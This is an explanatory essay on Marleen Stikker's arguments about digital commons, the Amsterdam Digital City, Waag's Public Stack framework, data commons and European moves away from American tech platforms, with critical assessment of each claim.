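# Marleen Stikker on digital commons and European digital sovereignty

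## Who Marleen Stikker is and what she argued before 2020

Marleen Stikker (born 1962) is a Dutch internet pioneer and the founding director of Waag Futurelab, an Amsterdam institute for technology and society. In 1993 she started De Digitale Stad (the Digital City), an online community that gave people in Amsterdam free access to the internet when few outside the universities had it. She now argues against Europe's dependence on Big Tech, the few, mostly American companies that dominate cloud services, office software, social media, phones and AI. She wants Europe to replace much of what they supply with open, publicly funded technology, and to hold the core of that technology as a digital commons. A digital commons is software, data, standards or knowledge that a community maintains and governs by shared rules, outside exclusive private or state ownership.

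Stikker's case relies on her claim that a public internet once existed and that commercial owners took it over within a few years. In *Het internet is stuk* (The internet is broken), Stikker (2019) tells that history from memory and warns readers that her own experience colours it.

### The Digital City

Stikker came to computer networks through politics. In 1991 she was working at De Balie, an Amsterdam debating centre, and helping independent media in Yugoslavia, where war had broken out. Telephone calls to Zagreb and Belgrade hardly ever got through, but messages over the internet did. Sending them required typing Unix commands on a black screen, and Stikker recalled in *Open de black box* (2020) that by 1993 it was clear this would scare most people off.

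That August Stikker went to a hackers' camp near Lelystad to look for people who would help her build an easier way to get online. She chose Hack-Tic, a hacker magazine that had started selling dial-up access to about five hundred subscribers through the University of Amsterdam. The city of Amsterdam and two ministries paid for a ten-week experiment tied to the March 1994 local elections.

The Digital City opened on 15 January 1994 with twenty telephone lines. Visitors dialled in by modem and saw a text menu laid out as a town, with a post office, a library, a town hall, a house for each resident, and a central station that led to the rest of the internet. Five public terminals served people who had no computer. Nearly ten thousand people signed up within weeks, and, according to Waag's *Let's Fix the Internet*, modems sold out in Amsterdam. A 1995 version turned the menu into a map on the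 web, with themed squares and blocks of personal homepages between them. Residents who neglected their page for three months could lose their spot on the map to a squatter.

The town hall gave residents access to Amsterdam's entire administrative information system, which the city had supplied on disk. They consulted it over nine thousand times in the first ten weeks. Real-life squatters in a building called Villa Omval searched years of council deliberations for contradictions and put them to the councillors. The councillors were taken aback, but the city still evicted the squatters.

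Stikker left in 1996 to work full-time at Waag, which she had founded two years earlier with Caroline Nevejan, who organised events at the Paradiso music venue. By then money was a constant worry, because the start-up grants had run out and no public fund existed for such a project. A foundation ran the City, so there was nothing to sell to investors. The City's income came from building and hosting websites for civic organisations, which drew attention away from its own residents. The founders refused on principle to patent their inventions, and they did not want to compete with XS4ALL, the access provider that had grown out of Hack-Tic. In 2001 her successor, Joost Flint, dissolved the foundation. The squares and cafés disappeared, and a private company went on selling e-mail and web services under the old initials.

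Stikker, who founded the City, concludes that public projects of this kind need a lasting base of public money. A less flattering explanation is that residents left for free commercial services that worked better. This fits the same dates, and if it is right, public money would be a weaker remedy. No technology giant bought the City or forced it to close, and it shut down three years before Facebook started. The takeover she describes happened around it, as the number of websites in the Netherlands grew from a handful in 1994 to half a million in 2000. The government had promised in 1994 to look after a public domain on the "electronic highways", but soon stopped talking about it.

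Stikker has since moved closer to the institutions she criticises. She has advised a European Commission policy strategy group, according to the Green European Journal. In 2021 the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences appointed her Professor of Practice for half a day a week.

### What makes a commons last

Stikker calls the early internet a commons, by which she means a public good that people maintain together. This definition combines two ideas that the Dutch interior ministry separated in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023). The ministry wrote that the state provides and manages a public good, such as street lighting, whereas a community of builders and other interested parties steers a commons. The traditional example of a commons is the village pasture.

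The standard account of how such communities hold out comes from Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. Many economists expected shared pastures and fisheries to end in ruin, since each user gains by taking a little more while the loss falls on everyone, and they saw no cure except private ownership or state control. Ostrom collected cases where villagers had managed with neither, some of them for centuries. In Törbel, in Switzerland, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight principles that the lasting arrangements had in common:

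1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules for use and upkeep fit local conditions.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors keep watch, and they are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the offence.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise themselves.
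8. In large systems, small groups run their own part within larger ones.

By this list, the Digital City was at best only partly a commons. It had house rules and moderators, but it failed on the third principle. Some residents demanded a say, and the founders, who were busy keeping the project running, saw the demand as a burden. Stikker was called the mayor, though nobody had elected her. She now calls this a missed opportunity and thinks an association or cooperative with the residents as members might have worked better.

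Ostrom studied shared resources that are depleted by use, such as grazing land. Copying a program does not deplete it, so a digital commons does not need to ration use, and her first principle becomes a question of who may change the code rather than who may run it. The work of upkeep is still scarce, because someone has to fix security holes and pay for servers, and every user has a reason to leave that to others. The ministry announced a fund to maintain basic building blocks of the internet, but its starting budget of €100,000 is small for the job.

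Outsiders can also take from a commons without giving back. Amsterdam opened its files in 1994 so that citizens could check on the council. By 2011 the European Commission was promoting open government data for their economic value, which it put at up to €140 billion. Stikker asks who collects that money, noting that a city that publishes its traffic data gives them to Uber, while Uber keeps its own data to itself. A licence can limit this kind of one-sided use. Her book is free to download under a Creative Commons licence, according to Waag's *The internet is broken*, and anyone who publishes an adaptation must release it on the same terms. This condition keeps the text open but doesn't pay anyone to maintain it.

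### Sovereignty, interoperability and lock-in

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, region or community to decide for itself about the technology it depends on. A council gives up some of it when it accepts free street sensors from a company that gets the data in return. When Stikker used the term in 2019, she began with individuals' rights to manage their own data and not to be manipulated. For example, someone buying a beer should be able to prove that they are over 18 without revealing anything else. She then listed the right of cities to control their information and of nations to protect their democracies.

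Personal and national sovereignty can conflict. A state that fully controls its networks can use them to watch its citizens, and Stikker spends many pages on Dutch intelligence and police databases that worry her for this reason. She argues that sovereignty can exist only inside a strong democracy, and she rejects the American kind that treats all government as an intrusion.

Interoperability is the ability of systems from different suppliers to work together and exchange data. E-mail is a familiar example, since a customer of one provider can write to a customer of any other because all providers follow the same standards. In 1994 two of the Digital City's builders attached a router to Amsterdam's municipal network, which gave every internal mailbox in the town hall an internet address. Citizens began e-mailing councillors who were barely aware that they had a mailbox.

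When a supplier's systems don't connect with others, customers can become locked in, staying because leaving would be too expensive or disruptive. People who want to quit a social network but fear losing touch with friends face the same problem. Stikker's main example, which she described in 2019, is a farmer who paid about €80,000 for a John Deere tractor. The company kept ownership of the software, and its licence forbade him to repair the tractor himself. When it broke down, he had to take it to an approved garage and pay for transport, the repair and the lost days.

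### What went wrong, in her account

The slogan predates the book, as Waag was already running a project called Fix the Internet in 2014. A newspaper article about the project, which Waag quotes in *Let's fix the internet in nrc•next*, put abuse by governments and secret services first and dependence on a few "super platforms" second. Edward Snowden had exposed American mass surveillance the year before. Over the next five years, the platform companies became the main focus of Stikker's argument.

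Meijers and Schouten interviewed Stikker about the politics of big data for the *Green European Journal* in an article published in February 2018. She argued that technology is not neutral, because people decide what to measure and what a system is for. For example, Dutch travellers used to be able to share a paper strip card with a companion, but the chip card that replaced it admits only one person. This suits the transport companies, and nobody asked how people want to travel. She also said data had changed in three ways: sensors and social media supply a permanent stream, firms can combine the streams, and business models have grown up around interpreting them.

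In 2018 she proposed a political remedy, starting with cities. A city buys technology by tender and can ask what data it would give away in the deal. She praised Barcelona for developing a strategy for municipal data commons. She also attacked PSD2, a European payments law that obliges banks to share customers' payment data with other firms if the customer agrees. The law was supposed to break the banks' data monopoly, but she thought it merely gave more companies access to the data. She said that if the EU spent its whole budget for the digital market on a commons strategy, "you would come a long ..." She did not name a sum or say who would govern what the money bought.

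Stikker explains the economics in her 2019 book with the term surveillance capitalism, which she takes from the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff. She uses it for a market in which companies make their money by collecting data about people in order to predict and steer what they do. It began with Google, which between 2001 and 2004 started to profile users from their searches and match advertisements to the profiles, without telling them. Google's stock market launch in 2004 showed how profitable this was, and other companies copied it. By 2019 a visit to a web page could set off an auction lasting milliseconds, in which hundreds of firms received details about the visitor and bid to show them an advertisement.

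She adds her own argument that lenders and investors provide money because they believe a story about future income. If they believe that data are gold, it makes sense for them to put billions into a platform that loses money every year. The platform sells below cost, drives out local competitors and then has to turn its users' data into revenue to repay its backers. This gives investors, even pension funds, a financial interest in weak privacy law.

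Her argument is persuasive about why start-ups chase monopoly but weaker about data. Uber, her main example, has since become profitable, chiefly from its cut of rides and deliveries. That looks more like the result of a dominant market position than of collecting data.

Stikker blames the business model rather than the network because she has seen other people run the same network differently. The Digital City's managers could have followed every user but decided that this would be unethical. Rob Blokzijl, a physicist in Amsterdam, was responsible for one of the world's thirteen main internet routers and could have intercepted or blocked traffic, but didn't. She argues that the loss of privacy was a choice companies made, not a consequence of the technology. The examples support this, but they also show, as she says herself, how much depended on the good manners of a small circle of researchers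 who knew each other personally, and a change of ownership would not bring that circle back.

The business model also does not explain everything on her list. Europe's smart electricity meters and the Dutch police's face database come from governments, and a ban on targeted advertising would not end them.

Her judgements about the technology itself have held up less well. In 2019 she regarded human-level AI as science fiction and doubted that cars could drive themselves safely outside controlled environments. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. But her question about AI was who owns the systems and at whose expense the owners profit, and that question does not depend on those forecasts.

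### The repair

Stikker calls for changes in how people design technology and in how the economy works, and she doesn't promise a quick fix. She wants future users to help decide what gets built, because an ethics committee that looks at the finished product comes too late. She would require banks to keep customers' data separate from commercial use. She also wants technology to be supervised the way food is, so that people can assume somebody has checked it. She repeated the food comparison in the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *AUAS students must be critical about digitalisation* (2021), and suggested that the university start with its own purchasing criteria. Waag has since gathered much of this into the Public Stack, a framework for judging technology layer by layer.

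Stikker proposes platform cooperatives, which return their profits to users and the city, as an alternative to what she calls platform corporations, such as Uber and Airbnb. But by her own analysis, the corporations win because investors let them run at a loss for years. Cooperatives have no such investors, and neither did the Digital City. Without public money, cooperatives would face the same funding problem, which is why so much of what she has asked for since concerns public budgets.

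Geert Lovink, a media theorist who helped set up the Digital City, had long shared Stikker's view that the internet was broken and had to be fixed, but by 2022 he no longer thought it could be. "We lost that battle in spectacular fashion," he said of the City's ideals in the University of Amsterdam's *The internet is headed for a point of no return* (2022).

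## Data as a commons and the Public Stack, 2020 to 2024

Stikker kept looking for a repair, and from 2020 she had a tool for it in Waag's framework, the Public Stack. It consists mostly of questions that a council, school or ministry can ask about any system it wants to buy or build, to check whether the system serves public values.

Engineers use the word "stack" for the components that together deliver a digital service, from the cables and chips at the bottom to the app at the top. Stikker adds layers below the cables for decisions that people make before anyone builds anything. In *Open de black box*, she puts values at the bottom, followed by governance, the business model, the raw materials and labour that go into the product, and then hardware. She thinks that people who want a better internet usually look too high up in the stack. Switching from Google's search engine to DuckDuckGo,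 for example, changes one application but leaves the phone and its operating system the same.

A rough version appears in the slides of Waag's *Public Stack Summit* (2018). Two years later, Waag and the digitalisation committee of the Dutch House of Representatives developed it into Waag's *Routekaart Digitale Toekomst* (2020). Stikker and her colleague Sander van der Waal presented the *Routekaart* that June, according to Waag's *Roadmap Digital Future*.

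### Four layers and their questions

Waag compares technology to an iceberg, because users see only the tip. At the bottom is the foundation, where Waag groups its questions under four headings:

- Assumptions: which problem should this solve, who decides when it is solved, and whose interest weighs most?
- Rights and values: how does the project protect human rights, and who speaks for future generations?
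- Governance and oversight: who has to answer for the project, and how can citizens call them to account?
- Social and economic considerations: who pays, who shares the risk and the profit, and what is the damage to the environment?

Waag then turns to the design process and asks who helps to think up the system, who tests it and in whose interest. It notes that designers, developers and investors normally decide these things among themselves, and that even companies that study "the user" don't always treat that user as a citizen with rights.

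The technology sits above the design process, and Waag divides it into infrastructure, devices, firmware, operating system and application. Four more layers connect these: data and algorithms, protocols and standards, security, and the service as a whole. Different people build and control each layer, so the opportunities to intervene differ.

The tip of the iceberg is the citizen's perspective, which is the position the stack puts its users in. In *Digital European Public Spaces*, van der Waal, Stikker and colleagues (2020) write that companies build a private stack for profit and treat people as consumers. In a state stack, a government builds the technology and treats people as subjects, whether for something fairly harmless, like an online tax service, or harmful, like mass surveillance. A public stack treats people as citizens, who can see how the technology works and have a say in it.

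The same report applies this to public space. People have rights in a park or a city square that a shopkeeper does not have to grant them in a shop. Van der Waal, Stikker and their co-authors looked for a digital equivalent of such public spaces and concluded that none exists. They class even Wikipedia as the shared property of a community, like a church or an allotment.

Stikker (2025) took this further in *Digital public spaces are essential to democracy but have eroded*, a text for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. She argues that physical public spaces need public technology as well, because libraries and broadcasters that meet their audience on commercial platforms cannot set the rules for the debate they host. She admits that people disagree about what a digital public space is. Some mean only platforms that citizens own and use for debate, while others include any component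 of open infrastructure. The definition affects who gets funded, since under the wider one almost any open-source project could claim money meant for democracy.

### A sensor network, layer by layer

Residents already measure the air street by street with open-source sensors in Hollandse Luchten (Dutch Air), one of the projects in Waag's *Research Agenda '25–'28*. Suppose, for example, that a city sets up a similar network and asks Waag's questions about it.

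The foundation, which includes the network's purpose, determines much of the design. Sensors meant to make a factory cut its emissions have to stand near the factory and produce readings that a regulator will accept, while a few sensors on lamp posts are enough if the council only wants to look like a smart city. The council should also ask whether the sensors record anything about people, as they would if somebody added a camera or a microphone. It has to name an official responsible for the network and find money to replace sensors after a few years.

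People with asthma and people who live beside the motorway should take part when the city chooses the locations. Van der Waal and his co-authors call this designing for the margins.

Cheap sensors tend to read too high in damp air, so somebody has to correct their readings. In her 2020 essay, Stikker uses air quality to argue that no data point is a plain fact and that people should ask who does the calibrating. If the city publishes the correction method, the factory and its neighbours can at least argue about the same numbers. Open protocols let the city replace one supplier's sensors with another's, and firmware that the city may update itself will keep them working if the maker goes bankrupt. A sensor on a balcony can also show when the household lights its wood stove, so the city might publish averages per street.

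At the tip, a person treated as a consumer would get an app with a coloured dot and advertisements for air purifiers. If the person were treated as a subject, the city would measure their chimney and send them a fine. A person treated as a citizen can look up the readings, check how the city corrected them and use them at a council hearing.

Some of the answers conflict. Cheap sensors let more residents take part, but a regulator may reject their readings. Averaging the readings protects the privacy of a household with a stove, but it also hides the smoke from the neighbours. The framework has no rule for resolving such conflicts. Van der Waal and his co-authors faced the same difficulty with video calls. Direct connections give callers more control over privacy, while a central server makes it easier to offer many features and keep them simple. As a compromise, they suggested a server run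 by an organisation that the callers trust.

Waag has since replaced the four layers with six "dimensions": power and representation, assumptions, ownership, governance, legislation, and ecology. Ownership and ecology, which the 2020 version covered under the foundation, are now separate dimensions. Designers also have to ask whether nature has a voice. None of the six deals specifically with hardware or software, which the older version covered layer by layer. For the air sensors, the older version is more useful to the engineer, though the new one helps the councillor more. Waag also names four criteria (economic, social, planetary and technological resilience) but doesn't say how to measure them or what to do when they conflict.

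Waag's *Toolkit* presents the idea as a workshop method, and International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, drew on it for a proposed "Democracy Stack".

### Putting a score on values

PublicSpaces, a coalition of more than thirty Dutch broadcasters, museums, libraries and festivals that Waag helped found, tried to quantify values. The coalition first wanted to build its own social media platform, but soon found that it could not, and turned to the software its members already used. *Creating PublicSpaces* (Bogaerts, van Dijck and Zuckerman, 2023) describes the resulting self-audit, the Digital Power Wash.

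An organisation lists all its digital tools and answers yes-or-no questions about each one. The questions fall under five values: openness, transparency, accountability, autonomy and user-centredness, which includes privacy. Each value counts for 20 per cent of a score from 0 to 100. The organisation then draws up a plan to replace or reconfigure the worst tools, and publishes the scores and the plan. Bogaerts and his co-authors think five years is enough to improve the whole collection, because organisations usually write off such investments within that time.

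The reported results come from one broadcaster, VPRO, which assessed nine of its 25 tools. Tracking pixels, which Google's parent company and Meta supply so that advertisers can target particular groups, scored below 20 per cent, and VPRO started looking for alternatives. It also decided to replace Google Analytics, which counts and follows website visitors, with Matomo, which does the same job and fits the coalition's values.

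So the audit led to at least one decision, but it's harder to say what the scores measure. Bogaerts worked for both VPRO and PublicSpaces, and the article includes no outside scores to compare with VPRO's. A product's score can also depend on its settings. Google Analytics, for example, scores higher if the user hides part of each visitor's internet address. Because all five values weigh the same, a tool that fails completely on one of them can still score 80. The coalition also left out data centres and other hardware, though Stikker's main point was that people should look at those lower layers. A program could therefore score well while running on Amazon's servers.

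Bogaerts and two colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on organisations being honest and that it identifies gaps without filling them. VPRO, for example, uses Facebook and YouTube to promote a documentary series critical of Big Tech, because the audience is there and VPRO's public funding depends partly on reach. A visitor counter is easy to replace when another program counts just as well, but a substitute for YouTube does not bring YouTube's viewers with it, however well it scores. Bogaerts and colleagues therefore want to change the funding rules and, ideally, make a PublicSpaces badge or something similar compulsory for organisations that depend on public money.

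### Neither company nor state

Stikker is most specific about ownership when she discusses data. In *Open de black box*, she uses the example of shared bicycles. Companies had flooded Amsterdam with bikes that people rented through an app, and she suspected the companies cared more about travel data than rental income. The city removed the bikes after half a year. She proposed a data commons instead, a pool of data whose contributors or users jointly decide who may use it, for what and on what terms.

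It would work like a road network with conditions of access. Any company that met the conditions could offer bikes through the shared system, but it would not receive its customers' data, which would stay between the customer and the commons. A company that needed some of the data would have to specify which data and why. At the time, she wrote, companies held all the data and councils had to ask them for it back.

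She wants to keep the data from both companies and the state because of surveillance capitalism and government surveillance, the same reasons she gave in 2019. In May 2025 she told a hearing of the Dutch Senate that the choice between companies and the state is false, as recorded in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2025). She said businesses can flourish around a shared resource as long as its core stays in the hands of a community. She reminded the senators that in the 1950s people routinely organised things in foundations, associations and trusts.

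These forms differ in who has power. The members of an association vote. A Dutch foundation, such as the one that ran the Digital City, has a board and no members. In a trust, which comes from English law, trustees manage something for other people and must by law put those people's interests first. Stikker did not tell the senators which form suits data. PublicSpaces is a mixture. A seven-member board runs the foundation, but the partner organisations decide on changes to its manifesto, who sits on the board, and the annual plan and budget. A data commons could copy that arrangement, with residents or cyclists in place of the partners.

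Stikker has sometimes given the state a larger role. In *Marleen Stikker*, an openresearch.amsterdam interview about a data agreement for the Amsterdam region, she compared data to energy. She said the public pays for much of the wind power in the North Sea, yet large private data centres seem to get it before local users do. She argued that energy should be a utility and that data should be one too, "publicly managed". Most people would take that to mean managed by a public authority. A commons could lease its servers from the city and still make its own rules, but Stikker doesn't explain where the city's power would end. Under the bicycle plan, too, the council would most likely have to exclude companies that break the conditions.

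### Data and the body

At the same hearing Stikker argued that privacy law wrongly treats people as consumers, who may say yes or no each time somebody wants their data. Nobody may sell a kidney, by contrast, however badly they need the money, because society has decided that the body is not merchandise. She wants the same protection for what she calls the integrity of the person, so that companies could no longer extract data first and ask later what they may do with it. She told the senators that this would forbid almost all current data collection.

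Stikker is a little unfair to existing law, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes data protection a right of every person, not only of consumers. But the Charter does contain the distinction she wants to make. Article 3, on the integrity of the person, prohibits making the human body a source of financial gain, while Article 8 permits the use of personal data with consent or on another legal ground. In effect, Stikker wants data to have the protection of Article 3.

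This is hard to reconcile with her bicycle plan, which, as she wrote herself, still creates a database. If taking data violates the person, it shouldn't matter much that a community takes it. The comparison with the body is less strict than it sounds, however, because people may donate a kidney or give blood even though they may not sell a kidney. By analogy, people could give their data to a commons for a purpose they know, but nobody could buy the data.

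In the 2020 report, van der Waal and colleagues present both UK Biobank and Driver's Seat as promising models, but only UK Biobank, which collects health data from 500,000 volunteers for research, would pass this test. Driver's Seat, a cooperative of app-based drivers, would fail because it sells the drivers' data to city planners and shares out the profit.

One could then draw a rough line between data to pool and data not to gather. Air quality, bus times and the number of bikes in a rack describe things, and a city can pool these data freely once it has made sure that they don't identify a household. Data on health and energy use concern people, and would be pooled only if people donated them. A bike scheme needs a record of who has which bike only until the bike is returned and paid for. After that, planners need only a count of trips per street. Nobody should gather the kind of data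 Stikker complained about to the senators, such as phone readings that show whether someone is lying down while reading. Readers don't need this tracking, and the data are mainly useful for influencing them. Stikker did not draw these lines at the hearing, and she did not say what exceptions a government would get for taxes or epidemics.

The comparison between data and the body has another weakness. A kidney belongs to one person, but a genetic test also reveals something about the sister of the person tested, and an electricity meter records the whole household's use. Salomé Viljoen, an American legal scholar, argued in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that companies value data largely because data about one person help them draw conclusions about others. She concluded that protecting each individual's dignity or property misses much of the harm, and that people need to decide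 together which uses are acceptable. If she is right, the case for treating data as a commons is stronger.

### Privacy, participation and upkeep

Pooled data are a privacy risk whoever owns them, and removing names helps less than one would expect. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Records of bicycle trips would be vulnerable in the same way. The usual reply is that a commons should share statistics, such as the number of trips per street, but not the underlying records. Stikker favours data minimisation, which means not collecting data the service doesn't need. She would also let people set limits on the data they do share, such as an expiry time of fifteen minutes. Her approach is safer, but it leaves researchers and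 planners with less data.

Participation is a problem for both the data and the governance. Only about 5.5 per cent of the people UK Biobank invited took part, and Anna Fry and colleagues reported in 2017 that participants were healthier and lived in less deprived areas than the general population. They said researchers can still use the data to study what causes a disease, but not to work out how common it is. An air network would suffer more from such a gap, because it is meant to show what people breathe in each street, including streets where nobody volunteers.

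UK Biobank's volunteers also give their data without governing them. The charity that runs it decides which researchers get access, and the volunteers don't vote on it, so it isn't a data commons in the full sense. Most people would probably not take part in meetings about their data anyway. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed a way round this in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). People would hand their legal rights over their data to a trustee of their choice, who would have to act in their interest, and they could move to another trust if they were dissatisfied. They would have much less to do than Ostrom's villagers, but the arrangement would lose some of what made those villages work, since the villagers knew the pasture and watched each other.

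The trustee and the people who fix the software have to be paid. Bogaerts and colleagues think public organisations could share the cost of open-source programs that none of them can afford alone. Dutch ministries paid for the Power Wash, but Bogaerts and colleagues warn that such projects need lasting institutional support once they are running, which the Digital City never found. Dutch school boards have meanwhile got part of what Stikker wants more cheaply. They negotiated as a group with commercial suppliers and got lower prices and stricter terms on privacy and control of data.

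## The case for leaving American platforms, 2025 and 2026

Stikker had long objected to what American companies did with people's data, and by 2025 she also feared that they might stop serving Europe. Donald Trump was back in the White House, and the heads of the largest technology companies had sat in the front row at his inauguration. In May the Dutch Senate invited her to a hearing with two other critics of Big Tech, the legal scholar Reijer Passchier and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University. Five days before the hearing, Stikker (2025) wrote in *Big Tech en de weerbaarheid van democratische rechtsstaat* that if Trump, Musk or Vance wanted it, Dutch computers would stop working, and society and the economy would stop with them.

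Her three-page position paper distinguishes three kinds of resilience. Social resilience is the cohesion of a society whose members meet on platforms that can set them against each other. Technological resilience means controlling the infrastructure and having people who know how to run it. Ecological resilience concerns raw materials, energy and water, including what AI uses. She told the senators that a country gains little from buying weapons if its citizens no longer agree on who the enemy is. Most of her concrete proposals, however, were about technology.

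### The prosecutor's mailbox

The senators already had in mind the case of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press had reported on 15 May that Khan lost his Microsoft e-mail account after Trump put him under sanctions. Passchier told the hearing that Khan could no longer do his job at all. Stikker said only that the court could move its data to another cloud, and that other services would be harder to move.

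Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. The company acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected, and said it was in touch with the court throughout. Khan lost his mailbox while the court kept its email service, and it remains unclear who disconnected him.

That may not matter much for Stikker's argument. American sanctions law forbids American companies to serve a person on the sanctions list, so a supplier that kept Khan as a customer would have risked prosecution. But cutting off one sanctioned official is a much smaller step than shutting down the Dutch government. No American president has tried that with an ally, and it would wreck Microsoft's European business. Microsoft had also promised in April to go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud services. The case supports Stikker's claim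 that American services can be cut off, but it gives little indication of how likely that is to happen to a whole country.

In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German state. openDesk includes two programs that Stikker had recommended to the senators: Nextcloud, which stores and shares files, and a chat program built on Matrix, an open standard for messages.

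### What she asks of governments

Stikker thinks public bodies give their IT departments the wrong instructions. A board tells the department to choose on cost, and is then surprised to depend on one supplier. She wants tenders to include strategic autonomy as a criterion, meaning the ability to keep acting when a foreign government or company withdraws a service. The billions now spent on Big Tech licences could then go to European suppliers.

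She gave no total, and Schaake told the same hearing that it was hard to find out what the Netherlands spends on cloud computing. The Netherlands Court of Audit had found in January 2025 that ministries had not weighed the risks of about two-thirds of their most important public cloud services. The government would therefore have to start with an inventory of the cloud services it uses.

Public buyers also face legal limits on how far they may exclude a company for being American, because the EU and the United States have both signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement. Stikker's technical conditions are easier to defend because any company may meet them. A tender can demand open standards, open-source software and a tested way of moving to another supplier. But an American company could meet those demands and still be subject to American sanctions law. To deal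 with the switch-off, the buyer would also have to ask which governments can give the supplier orders.

Stikker wants the government to review its digital plans as strictly as a finance ministry reviews spending. Under her proposal, as the Eerste Kamer's record describes it, no ministry could start anything with data, software or AI until it had passed what she called an "extreme bootcamp". Reviewers would check whether the plan keeps the state autonomous, whether its systems are interoperable and protect privacy by design, and how it would affect the environment. The Netherlands already has an advisory board that examines large government IT projects, but its advice is not binding. Stikker's comparison with a finance ministry suggests that her reviewers could block plans, which would also create a backlog.

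She also wants more money for funds like NLnet, a Dutch foundation that gives small grants, typically €5,000 to €50,000, to people who build open internet technology. Much of NLnet's money comes from Next Generation Internet, a European Commission programme that started in 2018. Stikker considers the programme proof that part of a better internet already exists. It has not been a secure source of income, because the Commission left it out of a draft research programme in 2024 and developers had to campaign for it.

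Stikker also proposes a Dutch Sovereign Tech Fund. The German original, founded in 2022, uses federal money to pay for maintaining open-source software that many others rely on. Of her proposals, this one best addresses the upkeep of a commons.

Stikker is wary of venture capital because investors eventually want to sell the company, and the buyer may well be Amazon or one of its peers. Europe would then have trained the talent and paid for the early research, and still have the same supplier. European companies do not always end up with an American owner, however. Passchier told the senators that Microsoft had in effect taken over the French AI company Mistral, but Microsoft had invested only about €15 million, and in September 2025 the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder. Stikker asked the senators to consider other forms of finance but did not name any.

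She also complained that the government looks after itself. It has a large IT budget, while clubs, care organisations and cultural institutions depend on Big Tech just as much and get nothing to help them leave.

### Moving a town hall's e-mail and files

Suppose a town hall with a thousand employees keeps its e-mail, calendars and documents with Microsoft and wants to apply Stikker's criteria. Open standards for mail and calendars would let it take its archive along if it later switched providers again. Open-source software would allow a second company to take over if the first went bankrupt or changed hands. Decentralisation would prevent any single firm from controlling everything. The town hall might then choose Nextcloud for its files, an open-source mail server and Matrix for chat.

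An organisation's IT department would probably advise against leaving American platforms. Stikker told the senators that IT staff hold certificates in American products and that consultancies earn a commission for recommending them. She also admitted that no European supplier offers everything Amazon does in one package. After the Dutch House of Representatives called for a halt to moves to American clouds, European providers said that they could supply some services and would build the missing ones together if a customer asked. Under this arrangement, known as the beehive model, one firm might supply the data centre, another Nextcloud and a third the mail, all connected through open standards.

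A town hall that buys from a beehive of suppliers can replace one and keep the others, but when something fails, each supplier may blame the rest. The town hall would need its own staff who understand how the parts fit together, or a contract that makes one supplier responsible for the whole system. The retraining Stikker calls for is therefore a large part of the cost.

She estimated that organisations could get rid of most of their dependencies in two to five years. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is a fair test of that estimate. In 2021 its digital minister planned to remove Microsoft Office from 25,000 computers by the end of 2026, and in 2024 the cabinet made LibreOffice, an open-source alternative, the standard for about 30,000 workstations. The state took six months to move its e-mail. By October 2025 it had transferred more than 40,000 mailboxes, with over 100 million messages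 and calendar entries, from Microsoft to the open-source programs Open-Xchange and Thunderbird.

Staff complained of outages and delays during the move away from Microsoft, and the minister, Dirk Schrödter, apologised to them. At the end of 2025, about a fifth of the workplaces outside the tax administration still needed Microsoft's programs because specialised software depended on them. Schrödter's ministry, which was responsible for the project, expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against €9 million in one-off costs that year. Its figures leave out the hours that staff lost while the mail was down.

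So her estimate looks reasonable for office software, provided that "most" does not mean "all" and that politicians keep to the plan when people complain. Munich's politicians backed down in 2017, when the council voted to return to Windows after the city had spent about ten years moving some 15,000 computers to the open-source operating system Linux.

Waag itself has used alternatives to American platforms for longer. According to Waag Futurelab's *ICT Jaarverslag 2025*, it rents servers from European companies such as Germany's Hetzner and runs only open-source software on them, so that it can move everything to another host. It buys Nextcloud as a service from a Dutch supplier, The Good Cloud, and its staff chat over Matrix. It has run its own mail system for more than fifteen years.

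Yet even Waag has not switched completely. Its bookkeepers use AccountView, a closed program, because the open alternatives would mean much more work by hand. Its designers depend on Adobe, although Waag has cut the number of licences. Most of the office still works on Apple computers. Only the IT and software department uses Linux, with a pilot for other staff planned for 2026. Colleagues find LibreOffice difficult because the buttons and shortcuts are in different places. They also have to keep track of several accounts and passwords, and they regularly end up using Microsoft Teams with partners elsewhere in Europe. If an institute that exists partly to promote open technology still has these gaps, a town hall should expect more of them. Waag did not publish costs or working hours, the information a town hall would want most.

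### The senators' doubts

Senator De Vries of the SGP, a small Calvinist party, asked whether people would put up with this. He said they hand over their personal details to get ten cents back on a jar of peanut butter, and that Big Tech can afford research departments that make its products convenient. Stikker replied that wanting convenience is logical and that the alternatives must be just as easy to use. As an example, she said people moved from WhatsApp to Signal because Signal is well designed.

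Signal is an awkward example for Stikker because it meets her objections to surveillance but leaves its users dependent on America. Its code is open and it does not sell data. However, an American foundation runs it, partly on Amazon's servers, and it stopped working for many users when those servers failed in October 2025.

The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the phone she recommends. Fairphone, which began as a Waag project, sells phones that are easier to repair. The French company Murena supplies a version without Google's apps, but that version is built on Android, which Google develops, and its processor comes from Qualcomm in California.

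She recommends Mastodon for social media. It is a network of a few thousand independently run servers whose users can write to each other, and it has no tracking or addictive algorithms. Good design is not enough to attract people, because they also want to be where their friends are. Waag has tried to bring in an audience by working with media organisations. Netkwesties' *Sociaal net van De Waag en wetsvoorstel Barbara Kathmann tegen big tech* described Waag's new social network, Oso.social, which the newspaper *Trouw* was joining. Stikker also announced an *Internet Survival Gids* for September 2025, a guide to help individuals regain control of technology.

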